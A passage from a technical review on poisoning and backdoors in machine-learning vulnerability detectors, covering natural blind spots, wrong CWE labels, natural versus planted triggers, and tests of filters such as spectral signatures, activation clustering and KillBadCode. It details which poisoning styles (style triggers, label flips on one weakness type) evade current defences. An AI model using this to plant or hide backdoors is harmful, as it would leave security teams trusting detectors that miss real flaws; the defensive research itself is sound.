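The experiment most similar to poisoning a vulnerability detector used images. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a small network that reads handwritten digits, using 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 that carried a small patch and the wrong label 7. On new images of those digits, the patch almost always produced a 7. On digits that had never been poisoned (5, 6, 8 and 9), it did so only 9.8% of the time. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled, unpatched images of 0 to 4 raised that figure to 60.5%. Adding other digits instead lowered it to 6.2%, so the extra data alone does not explain the rise.

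If weakness types behave like digits, an attacker who poisons only SQL injection examples may create a backdoor that also affects other types. A typical dataset would also contain correctly labelled SQL injection flaws without the trigger. These could teach the detector that the trigger marks code as safe, whatever the weakness type. If the attacker poisoned nearly all the SQL injection examples, the detector might instead learn that SQL injection is safe with or without the trigger, as Dahme's model did with trucks. Nobody has tested either prediction on code, and a small network for digits differs greatly from a language model.

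When Clarke and colleagues kept the German dataset at 30,000 examples and varied the poisoned share, the effect peaked at 59% with 30% of the examples poisoned and disappeared when all of them were poisoned. A team that trained a trial model only on a suspicious batch could therefore see no effect and approve it. Mixing more clean code into the batch would not necessarily make it safe.

### What to measure in a language-model detector

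An experiment on a language-model detector would have to distinguish three outcomes that can look alike in an overall score. It would need to measure recall on the targeted weakness type and on other types, each with and without the trigger. The table shows the pattern each attack should produce if it works perfectly.

| Recall measured on | Type hidden without a trigger | General backdoor | Backdoor for one type |
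|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted type, ordinary code | Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Targeted type, code with trigger | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Other types, ordinary code | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Other types, code with trigger | Unchanged | Falls | Unchanged |

Each fall in recall must be measured against the same base model fine-tuned on a clean copy of the same data, because fine-tuning alone can create blind spots. The experiment should also report false alarms on patched functions, because a model that has started to call everything safe would lose recall in all four rows. The alert-classifier experiment on Llama and Qwen did not rule out this possibility.

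To find out whether an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned examples or a fixed share of the dataset, researchers would have to vary the number of poisoned examples and the dataset size separately. They would also have to repeat the tests with several prompts and with rewritten versions of the same flaws, since Fetterman's results changed with both.

Having enough test samples may be the hardest requirement to meet. If true recall on a type is 80%, the standard error of measured recall is 4 percentage points with 100 test samples and 8 with 25. Holding back a fifth of DiverseVul for testing would provide about 25 vulnerable test functions for an average type. That is enough to show that a detector almost never flags a type, but a 10-point drop in recall could easily be chance.

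## Blind spots and label errors in detectors that nobody attacked

A detector can miss most flaws of one type without tampering, so a security team that finds low recall on SQL injection needs to know how often clean training produces the same result. The studies below mainly measured detectors trained on ordinary data, and none tested an attack on a single weakness type.

### Accuracy on the 25 most dangerous types

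In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Li, Bui and colleagues (2025) trained models on eight datasets and tested them all on BenchVul, a benchmark they built around MITRE's 2024 list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses. For each weakness type, BenchVul has 50 vulnerable functions and their fixed versions, so guessing scores 50%. Where real examples were scarce, they used language models to write functions. Seven researchers checked 275 of the pairs and judged 92% of them correct.

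The table shows results for UniXcoder, a code model of the same kind as CodeBERT. A fix is "valid" if its recorded changes are the security fix, without unrelated edits.

| Training data | Most common content | Valid fixes | Accuracy on BenchVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| TitanVul | Filtered merger of the seven datasets below | Not given | 77% |
| SafeCoder | Web flaws | Not given | 72% |
| CleanVul | Web flaws | 90.6% | 70% |
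| PrimeVul | Memory errors | 86.0% | 64% |
| DiverseVul | Fairly even mix | 60.0% | 62% |
| CVEfixes | SQL injection | 51.7% | 61% |
| VulnPatchPairs | No CWE types recorded | 36.0% | 52% |
| BigVul | Memory errors | 25.0% | 52% |

Even the best of these detectors scored very differently across weakness types. Trained on TitanVul, UniXcoder scored 93% on SQL injection and on command injection (CWE-77), but 58% on use-after-free flaws (CWE-416), where a program keeps using memory it has already freed. Trained on PrimeVul, it scored 76% on null-pointer errors (CWE-476) and 48% on server-side request forgery (CWE-918), a web flaw that lets an attacker make a server send requests. That difference fits PrimeVul's content, which is mostly memory errors in C and C++.

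These figures are accuracies, and an attacker cares about recall. Because each type has as many fixed functions as vulnerable ones,

accuracy = (recall + share of fixed functions passed) / 2

The detector cannot pass more than 100% of the fixed functions, so recall is at least twice the accuracy, minus 100%. That minimum is 86% for SQL injection but only 16% for use-after-free. At 58% accuracy on use-after-free, the detector could be missing 84% of the flaws and raising no false alarms, or finding every flaw and raising false alarms on 84% of the fixed functions.

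Chance also contributes to the differences between types. With 100 test functions per type, the standard error of an accuracy is up to 5 percentage points. Noise could therefore explain much of the spread for the model trained on VulnPatchPairs, whose accuracy ranged from 45% to 61%, but a range from 58% to 93% is too wide to be mostly noise.

Li and colleagues attribute the ranking of the datasets mainly to how many of each dataset's fixes are valid. The mix of languages and weakness types also matters. On the C and C++ samples alone, PrimeVul (71%) and DiverseVul (70%) beat CleanVul (67%) and SafeCoder (68%), although they ranked below them on the full benchmark.

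Natural blind spots are likely for rare weakness types. The seven public datasets together contained only 21 examples of hard-coded credentials (CWE-798), such as a password written into the code, and 166 times as many examples of the most common type. UniXcoder scored 60% on hard-coded credentials, and 83% after Li and colleagues added 100 artificial examples of each type to the training data. The gain may be inflated, because the same method generated test functions for types with too few real ones, and the model may have learned the generator's style. The result still suggests that a lack of examples is often enough to explain poor detection of a rare type.

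### Detectors that favour one answer

Some detectors give nearly the same answer to everything. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2026) measured this with CWE-Trace, a benchmark of 834 Linux kernel code samples drawn from 417 CVE records and covering 74 CWE types. Each vulnerable sample has a patched counterpart. The benchmark keeps flaws from 2025 separate from older ones, which models might have seen in training.

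Their Directional Failure Index is the share of vulnerable samples that a model flags minus the share of patched samples that it passes:

δ = TP / (TP + FN) − TN / (TN + FP)

TP is the number of vulnerable samples that the model flags, and FN is the number it misses. TN is the number of patched samples that it passes, and FP is the number it wrongly flags. A model that calls everything vulnerable scores +100 points, and one that calls everything safe scores −100. A score near zero means only that the model is about equally accurate on vulnerable and patched samples, whether that accuracy is high or low.

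Zibaeirad and Vieira tested eight models without fine-tuning. They asked each model about every sample twice, once without a hint and once with a CWE type to look for, and averaged the results. The table shows four of the models, with accuracy and shares for flaws from before 2025.

| Model | Vulnerable samples flagged | Patched samples passed | Accuracy | Index, before 2025 | Index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
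| DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | 97.4% | 2.6% | 50.0% | +94.8 | +90.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 72.8% | 29.8% | 51.3% | +43.0 | +27.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 29.0% | 70.4% | 49.7% | −41.4 | −53.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.9% | 92.4% | 49.6% | −85.5 | −89.3 |

All four models have about the same accuracy, yet one flags nearly every flaw and another misses nearly every one. The index changed little between old and new flaws, so memory of published cases does not explain the difference. These models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current ones.

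The wording of the prompt can affect recall as much as the choice of model. Mistral, another of the eight, flagged 88.2% of the older vulnerable samples when asked a general question, but only 20.1% when the prompt named the weakness to look for. A team that tested recall on SQL injection with a new prompt could mistake a drop caused by the wording for a blind spot.

Zibaeirad and Vieira also fine-tuned three base models on five datasets each. Their results show that a model's preference for one answer is stable over time but that fine-tuning can reverse it. This fits poorly with their conclusion that the base model's preference dominates whatever it learns in fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 started at −41 points on the older flaws, then moved to −88 after training on one dataset and to +86 after training on another. DeepSeek-R1 started at +95 and its five fine-tuned versions were between −32 and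 −99, but this comparison is unreliable because the untuned model had 7 billion parameters and the fine-tuned ones had 32 billion.

Fourteen of the 15 fine-tuned versions favoured the label "safe" on the older flaws. One of them, a Qwen3 model trained on Devign, flagged only about 1% of the vulnerable samples. Ordinary fine-tuning can produce a detector that misses almost every vulnerability. An attacker might want such a detector, but users would soon notice the problem.

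A detector that leans toward labeling code "safe" has lower recall on many weakness types at once, so low recall on one type means little without the same detector's recall on the others for comparison.

### Differences within one type

Recall can vary greatly even within one CWE type. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *It Only Gets Worse*, tested seven neural-network detectors. They show two nearly identical samples of a stack-based buffer overflow (CWE-121), where a program writes past the end of a temporary block of memory. One was detected and the other was missed, although they differ only in how the program passes data along.

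Wang and colleagues compared more than 500 samples by hand and identified four features that seemed to affect the verdict:

- a value reaches a variable indirectly, for example through a pointer
- the code calls a function defined elsewhere
- a value is set while the program runs and is not fixed in the code
- the code has more complicated branches and loops

Changing one feature at a time improved recall for all seven detectors, by as much as 35%, although the type of weakness stayed the same.

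Measured recall on CWE-121 thus depends on which examples the tester chose. If one test set contains mostly direct assignments and another mostly pointers, the same detector can appear to have a blind spot in one and not the other. An attacker could make the detector miss only the pointer version of a flaw, as in the cluster attacks of Jagielski and colleagues. Average recall on that weakness type would then fall only partly, perhaps to a level that looks natural.

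### Learning what code does rather than why it is unsafe

A detector may recognise the kind of function in which flaws are common without recognising the flaw itself. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) call this the Semantic Trap in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* They fine-tuned five language models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters on two datasets. Both datasets contained the same 24,747 vulnerable C and C++ functions, but the safe examples were patched versions of those functions in one and unrelated functions in the other.

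The models trained on unrelated safe code seemed to do well when the safe functions in the test were also unrelated to the vulnerable ones. When trained to answer without explaining their reasoning, they found 80% to 85% of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flagged 22% to 30% of the safe ones. When Huang and colleagues replaced the unrelated functions in the test with patched ones, the false alarm rate rose to 94% to 95%. The models had learned to flag certain kinds of function whether or not they still contained the flaw.

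The 94% figure may be somewhat too high. The same models found about 97% of the vulnerable functions in the second test, probably because they had already trained on many of them. Both datasets contain the same vulnerable functions, but Huang and colleagues split each dataset into training and test parts separately. A model that has memorized a vulnerable function would tend to flag its nearly identical patch too.

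Training on explanations as well as labels reduced false alarms on patched code to between 40% and 65%, but it reduced recall to between 46% and 69%. It also made the models less sensitive to harmless code changes such as new names or extra spaces, which lowered the F1 score by about 1 point at most, compared with 4 to 7 points in models trained without explanations.

Huang and colleagues also found that models trained without explanations did better when the patch changed more of the code. For Qwen3-8B, the F1 score rose from 50% on the smallest patches to 63% on the largest. But across individual samples, the correlation was below 0.1 in absolute value for every model. Small patches are also harder for anyone to judge, so this result only weakly supports the Semantic Trap. The false alarms on patched code are much stronger evidence.

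This habit affects how poisoning would show up in test results. Suppose a detector flags all code that builds database queries, and an attacker then trains it to miss SQL injection. It would probably stop flagging the patched queries too. Recall and false alarms would both fall, and a team that saw only the drop in false alarms might mistake it for an improvement.

### Wrong CWE numbers

Measuring recall by weakness type depends on the CWE numbers in the test data, and many of those are wrong. Zibaeirad and Vieira checked 281 samples in PrimeVul, MegaVul and LineVul whose CVE records also appear in CWE-Trace. They call these samples contaminated, meaning that a model might have seen the test case in training, not that the data was poisoned. By their count, about 31% had a wrong CWE number. Their table lists 193 as correct and 84 as wrong, and the 31% also includes four MegaVul samples that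 are in neither group. Common mistakes were recording a flaw's symptom as its cause and confusing related types of privilege error. The samples all concern the Linux kernel, so the rate could differ for web code.

Different sources also assign different weakness types to the same vulnerability. Li and colleagues compared datasets with the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) in December 2024 and found that the CWE numbers matched for 75% of PrimeVul's samples, 71% of BigVul's and only 43% of DiverseVul's. They attributed the mismatches largely to outdated or missing entries and replaced 12,127 inconsistent labels with the NVD's. Counts of examples per type in DiverseVul are therefore approximate.

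NVD labels can also be wrong. *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (2026) points out that a label can follow all the catalogue's rules and still contradict the security advisory, the patch or the code. It distinguishes these errors from imprecise labels and from cases where two weakness types overlap.

Wrong CWE numbers can hide an attack. Suppose a test set has 100 flaws marked as SQL injection, but 30 of them are really something else. If an attacker has cut recall on true SQL injection to zero and the detector still finds 80% of other flaws, the measured recall is 24%, which looks like a weak detector rather than a complete blind spot. Wrong numbers also hinder the attacker. Someone who mislabels every training example marked CWE-89 will miss the SQL injection flaws filed under other numbers, and the detector will still learn to flag SQL injection from those.

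A wrong CWE number does not directly affect a yes-or-no detector, but a wrong "vulnerable" or "safe" label does, and such errors are common too. Li and colleagues cite earlier estimates that 20% to 71% of labels in widely used datasets are inaccurate. Automatic labelling causes many of these errors by marking harmless functions as vulnerable. The attacker needs the opposite error, vulnerable code marked "safe". Many such errors in one weakness type would be more suspicious than a high overall error rate, though a faulty script could also produce them.

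### Backdoors that nobody planted

A model trained on clean data can also respond to a trigger. Researchers call this a natural backdoor, a pattern that changes the model's answer on many different inputs although nobody put it in the training data. The usual way to find one is to take the finished model *f* and search for the pattern *t* that minimises

average of L(f(c ⊕ t), "safe")

over a set of clean functions *c*, where c ⊕ t is the function with the pattern added and L is small when the model answers "safe". The same search can look for a planted trigger, so finding a pattern that works does not show where it came from.

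Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Securing Code Understanding*, applied this to three code models fine-tuned on the ordinary version of Devign. They treated all vulnerable code as one class and looked for variable and function names that changed a model's verdict. The table shows how often adding such a name reversed the verdict.

| Model | "Vulnerable" changed to "safe" | "Safe" changed to "vulnerable" |
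|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 57.2% | 18.1% |
| CodeT5 | 9.9% | 2.8% |
| UniXcoder | 73.8% | 62.3% |

In one example, CodeBERT stopped flagging a function after a single name in it was changed to `Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice`. A programmer is unlikely to write that name by accident. The weakness is "natural" in the sense that the model acquired it without being poisoned. An attacker would still have to search for the name, but would not need access to the training data.

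Chen and colleagues attribute natural backdoors partly to words that occur unusually often with one answer. They counted a word as biased if its link to the answer was more than three standard deviations above the average for all words. In two other tasks, code search and code summarisation, every trigger they examined contained at least one biased word, and removing it weakened the trigger much more than removing other words. Biased words alone did little better than random ones, so the combination of words matters. For the vulnerability detector, they instead changed seven training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, and the trigger's success rate stayed at around 40%.

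Zhang, Tao and colleagues, in *PELICAN*, had earlier found natural backdoors in models that analyse compiled programs. They tested 15 models on five tasks, such as working out a function's name or which compiler produced it, but did not test vulnerability detection. Adding three machine instructions made the models wrong on about 86% of the functions they had previously got right. A tool rewrote the surrounding code so that most programs behaved as before but used the added instructions in their computation, which makes those instructions hard to remove. Zhang and colleagues also used the method against two closed-source commercial tools.

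Planted triggers are usually stronger than natural ones. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, two planted backdoors succeeded almost 100% of the time on all three detectors. In CodeBERT, adding a planted trigger moved the model's internal representation of a function by 0.34 units in the first layer and 7.82 in the last, compared with 0.97 and 2.82 for a natural trigger. Functions with the trigger formed a separate group in the later layers of the poisoned model, but stayed mixed with ordinary functions in the clean model.

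This evidence is useful, but it comes from one model architecture and from planted triggers that worked nearly every time. Weaker planted triggers may look more like natural ones. With 1% of Devign poisoned, the style triggers of Ye and colleagues succeeded about 70% of the time, slightly less often than the natural trigger in UniXcoder. A trigger that succeeds 70% of the time could therefore be planted or natural.

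### What a blind spot says about intent

Researchers carried out the attacks described so far in their own experiments, which show what an attacker could do but not whether anyone has poisoned a detector that people rely on. Such a case could easily go unrecognised, because clean detectors already miss many flaws, few datasets have reliable CWE numbers, and a missed flaw looks the same whatever caused it. A lack of public reports would therefore be weak evidence that it has never happened.

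A blind spot on its own is also weak evidence of an attack. Suppose one detector in 1,000 has been poisoned to miss SQL injection, and 5% of clean detectors miss it just as badly. Among 100,000 detectors, 100 would have a planted blind spot and about 5,000 a natural one, so the chance that a detector with this blind spot was poisoned would be about 2%. Both rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but poisoning is an unlikely explanation whenever natural blind spots are much more common than attacks.

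That estimate should rise if the training data has plenty of correctly labelled examples of the type, if the detector does well on similar types, or if an earlier version trained on nearly the same data had no gap. Each of these makes the gap harder to explain by natural causes. The TitanVul result shows that an ordinary code model can find at least 86% of SQL injection flaws in a benchmark, so very low recall on these flaws from a similar model trained on similar data would need an explanation.

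Even clear evidence that wrong labels caused a detector's blind spot would not show that anyone mislabelled the data on purpose. A bug in a labelling script can mark every SQL injection flaw as safe, and the trained detector would be the same as if an attacker had changed those labels. Telling sabotage from a mistake requires evidence about people, such as who changed the labels, when, and what they knew.

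## Tests of filters that look for poisoned training data

A team that doubts its training data can run a filter over it before training a detector and delete the samples it flags. The filter can miss poisoned samples or flag clean ones. Even a small false alarm rate can remove many clean samples, because nearly all samples are clean. If an attacker has poisoned 1% of Devign's training set, a filter that finds all 219 poisoned functions and flags 10% of the clean ones also deletes about 2,160 clean functions.

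A filter is useful only if it flags a larger share of the poisoned code than of the clean code. If it flags 25% of each, deleting a quarter of the dataset at random would work just as well. Several published results are weaker than they first appear when judged this way. Most of the tests used attacks with hidden triggers, and none covered attacks on a single weakness type.

### How the filters work

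Spectral signatures and activation clustering both begin by training a model on the suspect data. The spectral signatures method then takes R(x), the model's internal representation of each function x (768 numbers in CodeBERT). Working on one label at a time, it subtracts the average, R̂, and finds the direction v along which the results vary most. The score of a function is its squared distance from the average in that direction:

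τ(x) = ((R(x) − R̂) · v)²

Suppose a trigger shifts 1% of the functions by 10 units along v, while all the others sit at 0. The average is 0.1, so clean functions score 0.01 and poisoned ones about 98. In real code, if differences in length spread the functions out more than the trigger does, v mostly reflects length, and the filter flags unusually long or short functions. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi therefore used several directions, and later studies usually use ten.

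Activation clustering records the activity of the network's last hidden layer for each sample, compresses it to a few numbers and splits the samples into two groups. The groups should be similar in size if the data is clean, but if it is poisoned, the smaller group should contain almost only poisoned samples.

ONION looks for trigger words in a sample. A language model computes the perplexity of the whole sample, p₀, and its perplexity without word i, pᵢ. If p₀ − pᵢ is large, removing the word made the rest much easier to predict, so the word may be a trigger. ONION was designed for ordinary text, and others adapted it to code.

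*Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that many harmless words in code are also hard to predict. The paper's filter, KillBadCode, adds up the effect of each token over the whole dataset. In one function, the harmless token `hex` looked more suspicious than the trigger `rb`, but over all functions `rb` stood out clearly. KillBadCode treats the ten highest-scoring tokens as triggers and deletes every function that contains one. Its very simple language model predicts each token from the three before it and needs only about 2,000 clean functions for training. Larger models did worse, probably because they use more of the surrounding code, so one odd token has little effect on their predictions.

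CodeDetector, by Li and colleagues, trains a model on the suspect data, finds the tokens that most influence its answers, and inserts each one into a set of test functions. If a token lowers the model's performance from p to pᵢ, and the relative drop (p − pᵢ) / p reaches a set threshold, CodeDetector treats the token as a trigger and deletes all samples that contain it.

A static analyser can also act as a filter. Vulnerability datasets are supposed to contain insecure code, so code that matches one of the analyser's rules is suspicious only if it is labelled "safe".

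### Results on hidden triggers

CodeDetector's developers tested it in 2022 on data that was 2% poisoned. It found all the poisoned samples for four of five kinds of trigger, including renamed identifiers and dead code. Between 73.5% and 99.5% of the samples it deleted were poisoned. For the fifth kind, snippets generated by a language model, it found only 40.8% of the poisoned samples because the snippets have few tokens in common. ONION did no better than chance on most triggers. For dead code, 1.8% of the samples it flagged were poisoned, compared with the 2% expected from random deletion.

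Sun and colleagues rebuilt CodeDetector from its published description and could not get good results, partly because it tests tokens one at a time. They planted a trigger in a model that recognises duplicate code. The trigger was a condition on a sine value that can never be true. Inserting any one of its tokens alone lowered the model's F1 score by at most 0.01, while inserting the whole condition lowered it to about zero.

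CodeDetector recognises a trigger by how much it lowers the model's accuracy, and Sun and colleagues give its threshold as 30%. On Devign, a perfect trigger makes the model call everything safe, but this lowers CodeBERT's accuracy only from its usual 63% to about 54%, a relative drop of 14%. At that threshold, CodeDetector could therefore never recognise a trigger on Devign this way. Li and colleagues do not report separate detection results for each task, so it is unclear how they got around this.

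Sun and colleagues ran the best comparison on vulnerability data, poisoning 1% of Devign. The table averages their results over five attacks, which used dead code, renamed variables and short additions to names.

| Filter | Poisoned functions flagged | Clean functions flagged | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 27.2% | 26.2% | 37 minutes |
| Spectral signatures | 26.1% | 13.2% | 36 minutes |
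| ONION | 25.1% | 69.2% | 23 hours |
| KillBadCode | 100% | 10.1% | 20 minutes |

Activation clustering did about as well as chance, and ONION did much worse. KillBadCode found every poisoned function, and a CodeBERT detector trained on the filtered data no longer had a working backdoor. Attack success fell from 99.2% to 33.5%, close to the 30.8% that the same triggers achieved on a clean model. However, KillBadCode deletes more clean functions than its listed precision suggests. Sun and colleagues list a precision of about 90%, which would require roughly as many poisoned functions as clean ones. When 1% of the functions are poisoned, precision works out at about 9%, which means the filter deletes about ten clean functions for each poisoned one. Even so, the detector's accuracy on clean code hardly changed.

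KillBadCode relies on a trigger's tokens recurring in many samples. It found 100% of the poisoned samples with CodeLlama's tokenizer but 8% with CodeBERT's. When Sun and colleagues tried to evade it with more natural-looking trigger words, it still found about 96%. But a style trigger, such as a rare form of loop, can consist entirely of common keywords, so KillBadCode might well miss it.

Filters also miss much of the poison when it varies between samples. *Train in Vain* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added fragments of real, working code to Java functions so that anyone who trained a code generator on them without permission would get a worse model. This attack lowers general performance and uses no trigger. With 10% of the functions altered, KillBadCode found 41% of them, and DeCoMa, a tool for removing hidden markers from code datasets, found 54%. Altered functions still made up 7.9%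 and 8.2% of the data left after filtering. Those figures imply that the two filters also deleted about 24% and 43% of the clean functions, so DeCoMa did only slightly better than deleting functions at random.

Training a classifier to recognise poison has not solved the problem either. Xiao and colleagues trained one that flagged every clean function. In *Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models*, Ghannoum and Ghafari (2025) trained CodeGarrison on four kinds of altered code, and it was 93.5% accurate overall. When they left one kind out of the training data, its accuracy on that kind fell to 60.9%. Those alterations were meant to mislead an already trained model, which is closer to evasion than to poisoning.

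### How much the trigger and the settings matter

The spectral signatures method can work well on one trigger and fail on another. Yang and colleagues, who designed the AFRAIDOOR attack, tested the method on data for models that summarise code. It found about 95% of the samples with a fixed piece of dead code, but only 1.4% of those with AFRAIDOOR's varied names. For models that guess function names, it found 89% and 30%, respectively. Activation clustering failed on every trigger. In 15 of 18 tests, its smaller group held more than a third of the data, although at most 5% was poisoned.

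Different settings can give much better results. *Signature in Code Backdoor Detection, how far are we?* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) also used code summarisation, and tested 28 settings of the spectral signatures method against nine attacks, combining three kinds of trigger with three poisoning rates. The usual setting uses ten directions and deletes 1.5 times as many samples as the attacker poisoned. Better settings lowered attack success in five of the nine cases, by an average of 50 percentage points. (Le and colleagues count six cases and report an average of 41.67 points, apparently including one in which both settings stopped the attack completely.) For varied dead code at a 5% poisoning rate, attack success fell from 100% to 4.3%. Against AFRAIDOOR at the same rate, the best setting deleted 15% of the data and left a dataset that was 0.33% poisoned, so it must have removed about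 94% of the poisoned samples.

A defender could not easily repeat this, because Le and colleagues picked the best settings by measuring attack success, which requires knowing the trigger. The best number of directions also depended on the poisoning rate, ranging from 15 or more at 1% to three or fewer at 5% and 10%. The low attack success figures reflect both the cleaner training data and a second check, since an attack also counts as failed if the filter blocks the input when someone later uses the model.

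Most tests report the share of poison that a filter finds, but in their study this share correlated only weakly with how well the filter stopped the attack (0.31, where 1 is perfect). The share of clean samples in the remaining data correlated much more strongly, at 0.76. This makes sense because a backdoor needs few poisoned samples. If an attacker poisons 10% of Devign's training set and a filter finds 80% of the poison, 437 poisoned functions remain, which is as many as CodePoisoner used to reach success rates of 89% to 100%.

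These results may not carry over to vulnerability detection. In Le and colleagues' summarisation tests, all the poisoned samples had the same odd sentence as their target, which probably made them easier to separate from clean samples. In a vulnerability detector's training data, poisoned samples share the label "safe" with about half the dataset. That may be why the spectral signatures method found only 11% to 48% of the poison on Devign, depending on the attack, even with fairly simple triggers.

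Triggers made of ordinary coding style are harder to find than inserted ones, but the most quoted figure for the difference is unclear. Ye and colleagues report in their abstract that the average detection rate is over 25.13% lower than for inserted triggers, but in their results they give 25.13% as an upper limit on the detection rate itself. Their figures for two other models are clearer. With 10% of the data poisoned, four filters found on average 18% of the style-trigger samples when the model was CodeT5, compared with 52% to 66% for inserted triggers. With StarCoder, they found 21%, compared with 54% to 62%. The gap is about 33 to 48 percentage points.

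Some results were much worse than those averages. With StarCoder, the two newest filters, BadActs and DAN, flagged 2.4% and 3.5% of the samples with style triggers, and nearly 5% of the clean ones. Activation clustering found 48% of the samples with style triggers but also flagged 26% of the clean code. It had found every sample with dead code, with no false alarms.

### Poison without a trigger

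All the backdoor attacks above leave some recurring pattern in the poisoned samples. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) tested filters on an attack that uses no trigger, so this study is the closest evidence on an attack that hides one weakness type. The attack targeted three small code generators, each trained on 1,200 pairs of a written task and a Python solution. It replaced secure solutions with insecure ones that did the same job and left the tasks unchanged. The insecure code covered several CWE types, and Improta reports the results for all of them together.

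The table shows the results for spectral signatures and for Semgrep, a static analyser. A filter that flagged samples at random would be right 5% of the time at the lower poisoning rate and 20% at the higher one.

| Filter | Poison found (5% poisoned) | Flags that were right | Poison found (20% poisoned) | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures, CodeBERT | 10% | 5% | 2% | 3% |
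| Spectral signatures, AST-T5 | 8% | 7% | 12% | 25% |
| Spectral signatures, CodeT5+ | 28% | 14% | 25% | 50% |
| Semgrep | 58% | 30% | 62% | 80% |

Spectral signatures did no better than chance with CodeBERT, the model used in most backdoor studies of vulnerability detectors. They did better with CodeT5+ but still missed about three quarters of the poisoned examples. The filter always flagged about 10% of the data, so at the higher poisoning rate it could find at most half of the poisoned examples, which partly explains its poor results there. At the 5% rate it could have found all of them, but it did hardly any better.

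Activation clustering's best F1 score was 0.40, with 20% of the data poisoned. Flagging every sample would have scored 0.33. On clean data, one version of the method flagged 61% of the samples.

Semgrep was the best of the three filters, and its F1 score rose from 0.40 to 0.70 as the poisoning rate increased. It found about the same share of the poisoned samples at each rate, although Improta describes the rise as better detection. Its flags were correct more often mainly because more of the data was poisoned. If 1% of the data were poisoned, only about 7% of its flags would be correct.

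Semgrep flagged 91 samples when nothing was poisoned, but only 38 clean samples after the attack replaced 240 secure solutions with insecure versions. The other 53 false alarms presumably came from those 240. If so, Semgrep flags about 62% of insecure code and 22% of the secure code that does the same job. Vulnerability datasets contain many patched functions, so 22% is probably a more realistic false-alarm rate for them than the overall 8%.

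Improta concludes that none of these methods reliably detects poisoned data that has no trigger. The dataset was small and the attacked models were code generators, so the exact rates may differ for vulnerability detectors. But the filters that rely on a model's representations failed so badly that a modest improvement would not make them reliable.

### Why flipped labels may be harder still to find

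The attacker in Improta's experiment changed the code, but an attacker could also relabel existing SQL injection flaws as safe without changing any code. ONION and KillBadCode don't use the labels, so they would flag the same functions before and after the relabeling.

None of these studies tested the other filters on flipped labels for one weakness type, so how well they would work is an inference. Spectral signatures and activation clustering depend on the labels because they use a model trained on them. A vulnerable function relabelled "safe" would be in the same class as its own patched version, which is correctly labelled. It would stand out only if the model represented the two differently, which detectors often fail to do. A small group of harmless but unusual functions might stand out more.

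CodeDetector could make the damage worse. After the attack, words that are common in database code might push the model toward predicting "safe", and CodeDetector might flag them as triggers. It would then delete every function that contains them, including those with SQL injection flaws that were still correctly labeled. A detector trained on the remaining data would have no examples of SQL injection.

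Accidental label errors look the same as deliberate ones and can hide an attack. If 1% of the "safe" labels in DiverseVul were accidental errors, the dataset would contain about 3,300 of them. An attacker who flipped two thirds of the labels on an average weakness type would add 84 more. A team could correct hundreds of labels without noticing anything odd unless it sorted the errors by type.

### Correcting the labels

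The direct way to counter flipped labels is to check each label against other evidence, and the easiest evidence to get is the labels of similar samples. Paudice and colleagues proposed this in the same paper as their label-flipping attack. If a large enough majority of a sample's nearest neighbours have a different label, their method gives the sample that label.

Like a nearest-neighbour classifier, a filter that relabels functions by a vote among their neighbours copes with scattered errors but can make concentrated ones worse. If an attacker flips the labels of 24 out of 40 SQL injection flaws, a majority vote among five neighbours of the same type corrects some of them but also changes many of the 16 correct labels, leaving about 27 wrong. The function most similar to a flaw is also often its own patched version, so the vote could mark genuine flaws as safe even when nobody has attacked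 the data.

To recover good functions that KillBadCode deleted, Sun and colleagues suggest training a second model on the filtered data and restoring the deleted functions whose original labels match its predictions. They report that this reduced false alarms. But such a model is only about 62% accurate at detecting vulnerabilities. Based on published error rates, it would also predict that about a third of the poisoned functions are safe, and these would be restored because they are falsely labeled safe. At a 1% poisoning rate, an estimated 73 poisoned functions would return to the training set, and Lee and colleagues built a strong backdoor with 21. Sun and colleagues did not report how many poisoned functions were restored.

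A second model used to check for flipped labels would learn the attacker's labels too if it were trained on the same data. A model trained on other data avoids that problem, but if it were only 62% accurate, it would dispute about 8,300 of the 21,854 labels in Devign's training set, and most of those disputes would be its own mistakes. The leading models of late 2026 should do much better, but none of these studies measured how well they correct deliberately flipped labels in vulnerability data. The closest evidence comes from TitanVul, a filtered dataset built from seven others, which produced a better detector than any of the seven. Nobody had deliberately poisoned those datasets, and combining them may explain part of the improvement.

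Experts can judge whether code is vulnerable without relying on the suspect labels, but this is slow. Reviewing Devign's public training set alone would take about 1,800 hours at five minutes per function, three times as long as its makers spent sorting commits. Reading quickly is unreliable, since the three participants who missed nearly all of AFRAIDOOR's samples spent an average of about two hours on 375 functions.

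Experts would need less time if a static analyser chose which functions they read. Suppose an attacker has marked 84 of the 126 flaws of one type as safe, and the dataset also contains 1,000 safe functions that do similar work. If Semgrep's rates on Improta's data held, it would flag 52 of the mislabelled flaws and about 220 of the safe functions. At five minutes each, an expert could check them in about 23 hours. That would leave 32 flaws mislabelled, about a quarter of that type, so most would be labelled correctly again. This would work only for types of weakness that the analyser has rules for.

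## Tests of methods that inspect, repair or trace a trained model

A team that downloads a finished detector usually doesn't receive its training data, so it can't filter that data. The team can still search the model for a trigger, check each piece of code before scanning it, retrain the model on trusted data, or compare the model with an earlier version. If the publisher shares the training data, the team can also trace a mistake back to its source. Researchers have tested the first three options on vulnerability detectors, always with backdoors that treat all vulnerable code alike. They tested version comparison and tracing on models that write text or code.

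### Finding the trigger and training it away

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding*, describe EliBadCode, which removes a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The user needs the model's parameters and some trusted functions. The method has four steps:

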